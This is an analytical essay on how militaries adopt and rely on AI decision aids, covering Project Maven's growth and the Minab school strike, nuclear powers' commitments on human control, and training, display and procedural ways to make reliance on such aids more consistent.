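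The 18th Airborne Corps, an army formation that deploys at short notice, turned AI targeting into a working system. MeriTalk (2024) reports that in 2020 the corps, under General Michael Kurilla, received a directive to become the army's first AI-enabled corps. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a trial that summer in which a program scanned satellite images and suggested a decommissioned tank as a target. Soldiers confirmed the choice, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

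For *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors who worked on the system. With about 20 people, the corps eventually matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell, which had more than 2,000 staff. Many people consider that cell the most efficient in American history.

The comparison shows a hundredfold saving in staff, but Kahn and colleagues cite it as a hundredfold cut in the time needed to target accurately. The corps also achieved its result in exercises, whereas the earlier cell had faced a real enemy. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* cautions that many claims about the effectiveness of such technology remain untested.

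Army leaders hope to reach 1,000 decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If 20 people shared those decisions equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

Some soldiers distrusted the software at first. One told an interviewer, "This s--- don't work." Probasco found that experience overcame this scepticism. Operators later switched off algorithms when they noticed a drop in accuracy, and when changing weather made one algorithm perform worse, soldiers worked with the developers to improve it. By then, their trust depended on how well the software was working, as calibrated reliance requires. The early sceptics may also have been right, since the first versions were probably worse.

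The Pentagon had reasons in its own data to doubt Maven. Air Force Times cites figures that Bloomberg published in 2024, in which Maven correctly identified about 60 per cent of objects, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its rate fell below 30 per cent. The Pentagon expanded Maven despite this record, which an institution averse to algorithms would hardly have done.

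Speed and volume made the aid attractive anyway. An executive at Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. Without the algorithm, nobody would have looked at much of what American satellites and drones recorded. The 84 per cent applies only to images that an analyst has time to examine. CSIS also reports that Maven has improved dramatically since the 2023–24 exercises, so the 60 per cent figure is probably out of date.

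### The war against Iran

Maven's user base grew about fivefold in the 16 months to September 2026:

| Date | Reported scale |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | A five-year contract to reach thousands of users at five major commands |
| May 2025 | More than 20,000 users |
| January 2026 | About 50,000 users |
| September 2026 | More than 100,000 users |

*Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) describes the contract, and the 2025 figure comes from CSIS. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, gave the last two figures at a conference covered in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). He linked the latest doubling to the war. Pentagon officials have an interest in making the system sound popular, but a military that avoided AI when lives were at stake would probably have slowed the system's expansion in wartime.

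CSIS reports that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran, ten times what would have been possible before the system existed. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* gives a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day.

These totals do not measure how often officers deferred to the aid. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude, a language model from Anthropic that Palantir had built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Officers may have approved nearly everything it suggested, or the two figures may measure different things. Many of the targets could probably be found without AI. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explains that the military mostly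 uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, while the White House's list included 1,450 industrial targets, most of which were presumably at fixed, known sites.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February, a strike hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, while the Arms Control Association puts the toll at more than 170, most of them students. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), the mission found grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime. By late October, the Pentagon had not published its own inquiry.

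Leaks give some idea of what the investigators found. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese news report that relays American coverage, lists flawed intelligence, outdated images and excessive reliance on AI. The military had classified the site as a military facility years earlier. Images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. In 2019 an American analyst recorded the change of use, but in a system that wasn't connected to the main military intelligence database.

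Some of Central Command's staff reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in intelligence. If the account is right, these staff made an omission error by treating the lack of a warning as a sign that the intelligence was sound. They may also have relied on Maven for a check it was never designed to make.

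How much AI contributed to the strike is still disputed. In March, Semafor's sources blamed people. Bloomberg later reported, according to EconoTimes, that Maven had recommended the site as a target, and retired general David Petraeus said a human had probably made the final decision. These accounts are compatible, since an officer could have approved a recommendation that rested on an old human error. Bad intelligence can also kill civilians without AI, as in two earlier American strikes in Afghanistan that Crootof (2026) places alongside this one in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*. Those strikes killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and ten civilians in 2021.

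The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that after Minab, Central Command tightened its procedures and also expanded its use of AI, this time to verify intelligence. Such a visible failure might instead have turned the military against the system. Horowitz calls this "adoption backsliding", in which early accidents create bureaucratic opposition to a whole technology. Something like it happened in 2003, when commanders withdrew Patriot crews' authority to fire.

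The Maven Smart System kept spreading. Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, reports that the Marine Corps told units at every level to give authorised personnel accounts from 1 October. By late November the Coast Guard was also pursuing Maven, according to Harper (2026), in *Coast Guard's updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*.

### Allies, Israel and Ukraine

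NATO allies also use Maven, according to CSIS, and some joined one of the corps's Maven exercises in 2023. The software can limit what each user sees by role and security clearance, which makes it easier to share with allies.

Israel's use of targeting aids in Gaza is much more controversial. Early reports said officers had only seconds to approve targets generated by one of them, Lavender. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong and that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept before a strike. If so, the main decision lay with whoever set the rules rather than the officer at the screen, but that would not make the strikes any more accurate. Neither account suggests that high stakes kept Israel's forces from adopting Lavender.

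Ukraine widely uses decision aids such as Delta, GisArta and Kropyva, which combine battlefield data and produce recommendations. Its drone companies have held back from full autonomy, in which software makes the final decision to strike. They worry about harming civilians and about how well the software works. Matviyuk, a drone developer quoted by Air Force Times, said that automatic targeting would find less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged.

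### What have nuclear states ruled out?

In a nuclear force, AI could process sensor data, assess whether an attack is under way, and recommend or carry out a response. Nuclear states' public commitments deal mostly with the last of these uses.

Processing sensor data is the least restricted use of AI. In the Texas National Security Review interview *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, Horowitz argued that some integration is inevitable because nuclear warning shares sensors with conventional forces. An army that uses AI to search satellite data for tanks will have AI in part of its warning network even if it never planned to. China has also tried to fuse data from several types of warning sensor, although this need not involve machine learning. There is little public evidence of what any nuclear state has fielded.

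An AI that assesses whether an attack is under way would inform the president's decision more directly. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. "Informing" seems to cover early warning. But a watch officer who reads an AI's estimate and passes it on is also a human in the loop, so the promise would allow an early-warning aid even if the officer believed its estimates too readily.

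The commitments on the launch decision itself are clearer. France, Britain and the United States jointly endorsed human control in 2022. In November 2024, presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was only a couple of sentences long and included no means of verification. Horowitz doubts that verification is feasible, since few governments would let a rival inspect the software in their nuclear systems. A ban on AI control would also still allow an AI system to recommend a launch to a human leader.

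Similarly, the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 made it national policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. But the United States and Russia were among the states that voted against a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control, which the UN General Assembly adopted in late 2025.

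Russia has published no equivalent commitment, by Horowitz's account. The limited evidence available suggests that its officials are also sceptical of letting machines decide, although during the Cold War the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to ensure retaliation even if an attack killed its leaders. Perimeter did not use machine learning. By most accounts, it would have checked for signs of a nuclear attack, tried to contact the General Staff and, if nobody replied, passed launch authority to lower-ranking officers. Scholars disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully operational.

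Russia is developing Poseidon, an uncrewed underwater vehicle that would carry a nuclear weapon, and some public sources suggest that it has tested one. Without a crew, nobody aboard could notice an error or intervene, although software would not necessarily decide when to attack. The American air force, by contrast, chose to keep a crew on its B-21 bomber. The general in charge of its bombers said in 2016 that he liked having a "man in the loop", particularly for nuclear missions.

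### Could higher stakes speed adoption?

Horowitz argues that a state's willingness to take risks with AI depends on how sure it is that its nuclear forces would survive a first strike. Leaders who are sure of this can wait and check a warning. A country that might lose its leaders and missiles in the first half-hour has much more to gain from a faster warning or response, so it may accept a less reliable system.

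AI in conventional war could increase this pressure. If an enemy's forces can find and destroy targets within minutes, leaders may fear losing the ability to give orders before they understand what is happening. Horowitz worries that such leaders would adopt launch on warning (firing before enemy missiles land) or delegate launch authority in advance. An AI that helped an enemy track mobile missiles or submarines would have a similar effect.

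This can happen when the stakes are equally high for everyone. Suppose that automating part of the response adds a 0.1 per cent chance each year of an accidental launch, and that such a launch would be as bad as being unable to retaliate. Suppose the yearly chance of a disarming attack is 1 per cent. If automation raised a vulnerable state's chance of retaliating after such an attack by 50 percentage points, the expected benefit would be 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.5 per cent of the loss, which is five times the added risk. A state with secure submarines might gain only two percentage points, giving a benefit of 0.02 per cent of the loss, a fifth of the added risk.

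As with the decision threshold, making both disasters a hundred times worse would not change either state's choice. These numbers are illustrative, and leaders would have to guess all of them. The most dangerous case would be a vulnerable state that also underestimates the risk of accidents because it trusts the software too much.

Authoritarian leaders may also want to automate because they often distrust their own officers, and software could reduce the number of people who might refuse an order. Horowitz also thinks leaders of every kind have an incentive not to automate, because they like to keep the final say. A leader who hands a launch decision to a machine gives up the chance to back down.

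The historical evidence partly supports the argument that vulnerability leads states to riskier uses of AI. The Soviet Union, which built Perimeter, feared losing its leadership to an American attack. But China has also worried about American first strikes for decades, and it still agreed to human control in 2024. China has other ways to protect its ability to retaliate, such as building more warheads. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) expect its arsenal to grow from about 600 warheads to around 1,500 by 2035. Horowitz treats the link between vulnerability and risky uses of AI as a prediction that future evidence will have to test.

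Leaders might also automate nuclear launch to make their threats more believable. Carrying out a threat against a nuclear power would invite retaliation, so the other side may expect a human leader to back down. An automated system would launch without giving the leader a chance to do so.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea on more than 100 British members of parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public. Participants imagined that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and threatened a nuclear attack if NATO intervened. Some read that an automated system would carry out the threat, and others read that people would. The public was over 13 percentage points more likely to believe the automated threat. The politicians were nine points more likely to favour backing down when the threat was automated, although on average they did not find it more credible. If each version went to about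 50 politicians, a nine-point gap could easily be due to chance.

The result for the public is stronger, but it concerns how people react to an enemy's machine, not whether they would follow advice from their own side's. It still shows why a government might want to automate its gravest decisions. A machine's lack of human judgement makes people uneasy, but it could also make the machine useful as a threat.

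### What else could explain the pace?

Distrust has delayed the adoption of military technology before. In the American Civil War, leading Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles even though breech-loading and repeating rifles were mature, and this probably hurt their army's performance. Horowitz uses the case to illustrate a "trust gap", a period when people trust a technology less than it deserves. In his model, the gap follows an early period of overconfidence and ends as people gain experience.

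Maven does not fit that sequence neatly. Many of its first users were sceptical, and the investigators reportedly found excessive reliance on it after it had come into wide use. The sequence may also differ between an institution and its members. Senior officials were enthusiastic about Maven while some soldiers still thought it did not work.

Horowitz describes the difficulty of validating AI as a key obstacle to its adoption by the American military. Doubting a system because it is untested is different from being averse to AI. The 18th Airborne Corps made Maven easier to validate by developing the software in 90-day cycles, each with an exercise that soon exposed mistakes. Nobody can test a nuclear warning aid against real attacks in this way. This could explain much of the difference in how quickly targeting and nuclear forces have adopted AI, even if officers were equally willing to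 trust it in both.

**Budgets and contracts.** Maven moved between offices for years. In *Pentagon's Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says* (Demarest 2022), an official blamed Congress for holding up one of these moves. In 2024 the army's version still had no guaranteed long-term funding, and Probasco found that some companies had worked on it at a loss. Flexible research contracts helped the team bring in new suppliers quickly, but they were a poor substitute for a permanent budget. The project's shift from intelligence analysis to artillery also caused friction between the two communities, partly over money.

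**Data and computing power.** Cukor said that before Maven, analysts spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. The missing note about the school in Minab suggests the problem persists. The military also needs secure computers to train AI on classified data, which Mazol called one of its biggest challenges. So a commander who wants to use AI may have to wait for hardware or access to a database.

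Law has done little to slow Maven, because the system works within existing procedures that require people to approve strikes. Disagreements with suppliers over acceptable use have caused more trouble. In 2026, Anthropic refused to allow the Pentagon "any lawful use" of Claude and wanted to keep its restrictions on domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Anthropic challenged the label in court. The dispute threatened one component of Maven while the system as a whole was growing quickly.

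Rivalry and orders from above have pushed the Pentagon to adopt Maven. Work founded the project to keep an advantage over "increasingly capable adversaries", and Kurilla continued to support it when he later led Central Command. In March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a program of record, a formal programme in the defence budget, by the end of September. The department had already raised the ceiling on its contract with Palantir to nearly $1.3 billion, and it requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system in its budget for fiscal year 2027. These decisions show strong institutional demand for a tool that helps to kill people, even though war-college officers expressed a slight preference for less lethal uses.

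Horowitz thinks the Pentagon has been too slow to expand uses of AI that have proved effective, so there has been real delay, but the known reasons for it have more to do with organisation than with fear of grave decisions. If reluctance over high stakes were the main cause, we would expect the military to use AI first for harmless tasks and to hesitate as tasks became more lethal. Maven partly fits this pattern because it started with intelligence analysis, but the army soon turned it towards artillery, and the system then spread fastest around a war.

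Maven is not a representative case, though, because Probasco chose it to learn how a successful project overcame the usual obstacles. If a commander rejected another aid because the decision seemed too serious for a machine, that project may have ended without anyone writing about it. A fair test would compare many proposed systems, including failed ones, and record the danger of each use along with the system's accuracy, funding and data.

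The nuclear commitments fit better with the idea that high stakes slow adoption, but a leader with no aversion to algorithms could make the same commitments out of reasonable caution. States have ruled out machine control most clearly for the decision to use nuclear weapons, which they can hardly test, cannot reverse and want to keep for themselves. Secure nuclear powers also gain little from automating it.

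### Who decides, and who must rely on the aid?

The people who decide to adopt an aid seldom have to act on its advice. Officials such as Work and Feinberg controlled budgets and policy, while analysts and officers decide whether to believe a particular yellow box. Kurilla judged the corps's team by how efficiently it could target, which gave its members a strong reason to make the system useful but less reason to value a careful user who slowed the process.

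Senior leaders also receive advice themselves. Horowitz thinks a leader who rose through expertise might disregard an algorithm that deserves attention, while another might become infatuated with new technology.

An officer may face blame for accepting a bad recommendation, which may kill civilians, or for rejecting a good one, which may kill soldiers. After Minab, Palantir disclaimed responsibility for the data, and Petraeus emphasised that a human had probably made the final call. Officers who expect to answer for such mistakes could reasonably demand more evidence than the officials who bought the system did.

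A fielded tool can go partly unused. Maven's users can rely on its map and messaging while ignoring its object detections, as the soldiers did when they switched off weak algorithms. A count of 100,000 users would not show which features people use, or whether everyone with an account uses the system regularly. The Marine Corps told each command to name a person to lead implementation, which would be unnecessary if access alone were enough.

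Refusing to use Maven at all is becoming harder. The Pentagon's AI chief told Defense One that it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). An officer who distrusts Maven's recommendations may still need it to find friendly troops, request a strike or see the latest images. That officer could reject individual suggestions, but would have to do so while a commander expected the cell to keep up its pace.

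## What makes reliance on a decision aid more consistent?

A commander could make reliance on an aid perfectly consistent by ordering every crew to follow it or by switching it off. Getting every crew to follow good advice and reject bad advice is much harder. Training, software design and procedure can all help, but most measures that discourage crews from following bad advice also risk making them reject good advice, and vice versa.

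### Training and test records

Officers need to know how well an aid performs before they can judge how much to rely on it. The West Point cadets apparently used such information, since they changed their answers more often when advised by a thoroughly tested adviser than by one still in testing.

The cadets scored about twice as high as the civilians on questions about AI and were more doubtful about its accuracy. Civilians who thought AI was more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while cadets who disagreed outnumbered those who agreed by seven points. Yet Kahn and colleagues found that the two groups had almost the same overall trust in AI (0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1).

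Training that reduces automation bias may not reduce aversion, and could increase it. The West Point study found that wrong advice misled cadets less often than it misled civilians, but it found no such difference in how often they rejected correct advice. Its count of rejections is unreliable, but the general point doesn't depend on it. Suppose officers follow 60 per cent of the advice that contradicts them, whether it is right or wrong, and a course teaches them to follow only 30 per cent. They will make half as many errors from wrong advice, but reject 70 per cent of correct advice instead of 40.

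A course should therefore measure both errors. It should also tell officers more than that an aid is well tested, because the aid may have performed badly in those tests. Error rates for clear weather, haze and camouflage would be more useful, especially alongside the officer's own scores in the same conditions. *Knowing About Knowing* warns that people who overestimate their own competence may fail to rely on AI appropriately.

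Plummer (2025), in *Warfighters, Not Engineers, Decide What AI Can Be Trusted*, wants Congress to require an assessment of operators' trust before an AI system enters production. Operators would test the system in the field and ask, for example, whether it works with poor communications, reduces their mental load and fails gracefully, and their answers would help later users. Plummer would weigh operators' trust alongside other criteria, such as cybersecurity. Their confidence would be a poor test on its own, since people in the drone experiments thought highly of a robot that was guessing.

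### Practice with staged failures

People who have never seen an aid fail have little reason to keep checking it. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Trainers could counter this by staging failures. In Tao's simulated nuclear crises, when the AI gave bad advice, participants who had seen it fail once ordered a strike about as rarely as people who had no AI.

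But a staged failure can also cause lasting distrust. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) suggests that people rely less on algorithms after an error because they had expected too much and doubt that algorithms can learn from mistakes. One error should usually change an opinion very little. If an officer has seen an aid get 95 out of 100 labels right and it then gets the next one wrong, the officer's estimate of its accuracy should fall from 95 to about 94 per cent.

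A test that contains only bad advice can't distinguish healthy checking from general distrust. These illustrative figures show why:

| | Follows correct advice | Follows wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Before the staged failure | 90% | 60% |
| Afterwards, if people learned to check | 85% | 20% |
| Afterwards, if people came to distrust the aid | 25% | 20% |

Researchers could tell the two apart by showing some officers a failure with a recognisable cause, such as fog, some an unexplained failure, and others no failure. All of them would then get a mix of right and wrong advice, in fog and in clear weather. Officers who had learned the right lesson would become more careful in fog but still follow the aid on clear days. Researchers could repeat the test a month later to see whether the effect lasted, and include a human adviser who made the same mistakes to see whether people judged the machine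 more harshly.

Some evidence suggests that distrust of one machine need not spread to others. Researchers had fighter pilots work with several drones, one of them unreliable, and found no sign that the unreliable drone lowered the pilots' trust in similar ones, according to PsyPost's *study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*. The unreliable drone did demand more mental effort. Joseph Lyons, one of the researchers, said that the result needs replicating. It also doesn't show whether pilots would trust the faulty drone again after a repair.

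Exercises for early-warning crews carry an additional danger, because simulated data can reach the live system, as happened in November 1979, when a simulated attack appeared on NORAD's display. These exercises need equipment that cannot send anything to the real command posts.

### Letting users adjust the output

People are much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can change its answers slightly. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people to predict how high-school students had ranked on a mathematics test. Participants could use a statistical model that was off by an average of 17.5 percentile points. Of those who had to accept its forecasts unchanged, 32 per cent chose to use it, compared with 76 per cent of those who could adjust each forecast by up to ten points.

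People were more likely to choose the model when they could adjust it, but how much they could adjust it hardly mattered. In a second experiment, with 816 people, 47 per cent chose the model when they could not adjust it, compared with 71 per cent when they could adjust it by ten or five points and 68 per cent when they could adjust it by only two. People who could make adjustments also forecast more accurately, because more of them used the model. In a third experiment, people who had been free to adjust the model were more likely to choose an algorithm again, even after learning how they had performed.

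In a supplementary experiment, people also preferred another participant's forecasts when they could modify them, so part of this effect is not specific to machines.

A decision aid already gives its user more control than this. The closest equivalent in the first experiment was a group that saw the model's forecasts and could use them as much or as little as they liked. Their answers differed from the model's by 8 points on average, compared with 19 points for people who made forecasts without seeing the model's. So officers who already have the final say may gain little from an extra control, but it would matter more for a system that acts by itself.

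Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that people often make an algorithm's forecasts worse by adjusting them. Even a small adjustment can matter if a decision depends on a threshold. If the rule is to act above 80 per cent and the aid estimates 79, one officer might add two points and act while another leaves the figure alone and waits. Letting officers adjust the estimate would then get more of them to use the aid but make their decisions less consistent.

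A safer option may be to let users choose between models or settings before an operation. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* reports that this can make users more satisfied and reduce later adjustments. People don't always choose the best model, but they often avoid the worst ones. Maven's users exercised similar control when they switched off algorithms that had become less accurate.

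### Explanations and displayed confidence

An explanation can help an officer decide whether a piece of advice makes sense. If an aid highlights the part of an image that led it to report a missile launcher, the officer may see that the part is only a shadow. Explanations might also reduce aversion to algorithms. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) notes that people often see algorithms as black boxes and may therefore avoid them even when they lead to better results.

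An explanation can make bad advice more convincing. Kahn and colleagues, citing a 2025 paper by Romeo and Conti, report that the best designs encourage people to verify the output themselves. Explanations that are simplistic or demand a lot of mental effort can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. *Knowing About Knowing* describes research in which a more elaborate presentation instead made people less inclined to favour algorithmic advice, apparently because it was harder to process. The same explanation could therefore make an inexperienced officer too trusting and an overloaded one too dismissive.

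An aid can also display a confidence level for each answer. The cadets saw a description of how thoroughly the adviser had been tested. Defense One called that description the AI's "own confidence indicators", but it applied to the aid in general rather than to its answer about the aircraft on the screen.

That difference can change what an officer should do. Suppose an aid is right 99 per cent of the time in clear weather and 81 per cent in haze. If half the images are hazy, its overall accuracy is 90 per cent. An officer who is right 85 per cent of the time in both conditions would follow the aid every time if they knew only the overall figure. With the separate figures, the officer would follow it in clear weather and use their own judgment in haze, if both kinds of error did equal harm.

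The display helps only if its figures are accurate. About nine in ten of the labels that an aid marks as 90 per cent certain should be right. A force can check this for a targeting aid by comparing its labels with the confirmed contents of thousands of images. If the enemy introduces a new decoy, however, the aid may assign high certainty to wrong labels, and officers who have learned to rely on the display would be the most likely to be misled.

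### How fighter pilots accepted an automatic rescue system

American fighter pilots at first resisted the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), which takes control when an aircraft is about to hit the ground, pulls it up and returns control to the pilot. It is meant for pilots who have lost consciousness or become disoriented. Auto-GCAS acts without the pilot's approval, so it is not a decision aid, but its success still depends on pilots' acceptance because they can turn it off.

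ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021) describes "fierce resistance" from pilots to a collision avoidance technology in development since at least 1983. For *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Lyons, Ho and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 test pilots to learn what had changed. The pilots cared most about avoiding false alarms. The designers had ranked their aims accordingly, with doing no harm first, staying out of the pilot's way second, and avoiding a collision third.

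The designers of Auto-GCAS asked pilots to fly towards the ground, pull up when they reached the limit of their comfort, and rate their anxiety. From this, the designers found the point at which an automatic pull-up would no longer seem premature. The system has to act between that point and the last moment at which the sharpest possible pull-up would still clear the ground.

Pilots also knew that the system was designed to prevent up to 98 per cent of the types of crash seen in the past, and they had seen it work in tests. Two arrows on the cockpit display move together as the system gets closer to intervening, so it doesn't take pilots by surprise. The manoeuvre is familiar because it follows the way pilots learn to pull up. ASASI also credits extensive surveys and interviews with pilots and repeated redesign. These reasons are plausible, but the evidence is qualitative, and test pilots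 with long experience of the system may have been easier to convince than an ordinary squadron.

The first rescues soon followed. Jackman's *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (2016) describes a cockpit-display video of what was considered the fourth confirmed save. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 12 saves and 13 pilots.

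The technology reached the F-35 in 2019. The US Navy plans to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to the trade magazine Aviation Week. In December, NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reported that Israel would soon fit it to its F-16s. This is good evidence of adoption, but the saves don't measure trust, because the system also rescues pilots who doubt it but leave it on.

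Some of the early resistance may have been reasonable. Earlier systems were prone to false alarms and, because they only gave warnings, could not help an unconscious pilot. A system that takes control too early could ruin an attack or endanger the aircraft. The pilots were concerned about interference, which the designers could fix without persuading anyone to trust machines in general.

Pilots could also trust the system too much. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who expect it to save them might fly more aggressively and use the arrows to judge how much closer to the ground they can go. Pilots of private aircraft face a similar danger. Walsh (2026), in *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents*, reports a safety group's warning that relying too heavily on autopilot and losing the skill of flying by hand can contribute to fatal crashes into the ground.

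Nuclear warning lacks the quick, visible feedback that helped pilots judge Auto-GCAS. When Auto-GCAS saves a pilot, the flight data show the dive and the recovery, and the pilot can tell the squadron about it. An unnecessary pull-up is just as obvious. Early-warning crews will see only false alarms unless a nuclear attack happens, so they can learn to distrust alarms but can't learn from experience that the aid would recognise an attack. Foreign test launches provide some feedback about whether sensors can detect missiles, but not about whether an aid would correctly interpret the start of a war.

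### Agreeing on the rules before a crisis

Officers who agree about an aid's accuracy can still act differently because they weigh the possible losses differently. A force can remove this difference by agreeing in advance on a threshold for following the aid's advice, when there is time to argue about how much worse a wrong strike is than a missed target.

Independent confirmation can make such officers act alike even if they never agree on a threshold. In the earlier targeting example, the two officers disagreed about whether to strike when they had only the aid's flag. Once an equally accurate analyst had also examined the candidate, both would strike if the analyst agreed with the flag and hold fire if not.

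Confirmation and agreed thresholds can both cause misses. Confirmation takes time, and an enemy who learns a fixed threshold may try to stay just below it. A threshold can also be wrong for a situation that nobody foresaw. Rules written after an accident may overcorrect, as when Patriot crews lost their authority to fire and had to wait for permission that could come too late. The support for agreed thresholds comes mainly from decision theory, while confirmation is also supported by cases in which crews resolved nuclear false alarms by checking their sensors.

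Recording overrides would help a force find out whether its people reject good advice. The record should include the officer's first judgement, the advice, the final decision and what the target turned out to be. Without the first judgement, nobody can tell whether the advice changed the decision. But officers who give a first judgement may become attached to it. If they see the advice first, they may rely on it too readily, as Dietvorst and colleagues suspect happened to participants who saw the model's forecast before making their own.

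People may also override an algorithm to appear skilled. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) models this with a worker who may be more or less skilled than the algorithm. If only the best workers overrode it, every override would be proof of skill, so weaker workers would start doing it too. In the resulting equilibrium, workers override the algorithm even when their own information is worse, and the problem grows as the algorithm becomes less certain. The paper cites research in which 90 per cent of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it.

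A commander who praises officers for overriding a decision aid could encourage them to reject good advice, while requiring a written explanation for every override could lead them to accept bad advice because it is easier. Commanders would do better to review samples of both accepted and rejected recommendations, and to judge each decision by what the officer could have known at the time.

### What if everyone relies on a flawed aid?

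Consistency is especially useful when forces have to work together. In *Trusted Partners*, Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021) warn that allies could struggle to coordinate if some commanders are more reluctant than others to use AI. But if every unit relies on the same aid in the same way, they will all repeat its mistakes. Kahn and colleagues point out that procedures that call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants could cause harm even if no individual operator is biased. They suggest testing this with teams in a laboratory.

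Variety in how people rely on an aid is worth having when avoiding many simultaneous errors matters more than minimising the total. Suppose ten air-defence posts each make one decision a day using the same aid, which gives them all correct advice on 99 days out of 100 and wrong advice on the other day. If every post follows the aid, they make ten errors in 100 days, all on the same day. If five posts instead ignore it and make their own decisions, they might be right 90 per cent of the time, with errors independent of the aid's and of each other's. The ten posts would then make about 55 errors in 100 days, but only five or six on the day the aid fails.

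Uniform reliance is better here unless ten errors on one day are more than 55 times as bad as a single error. They could be that bad if simultaneous failures would open a whole border to attack or make a false alarm look real to national leaders, but probably not if each error does separate damage. The comparison also depends on how often the aid fails. If it failed on ten days in 100, universal reliance would cause 100 errors, no fewer than if every post decided for itself, and all of them would fall on those ten days.

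A force can make its crews more consistent without having them all make the same mistake if they follow the same rule but use different evidence. The rule might require every post to get confirmation from a source that does not share the aid's sensors or software. A commander could also have one post, without authority to fire, judge the same aircraft without seeing the aid's output. If that post's answers suddenly began to differ from the others', the commander would have a reason to check the aid before the other posts acted on it again.
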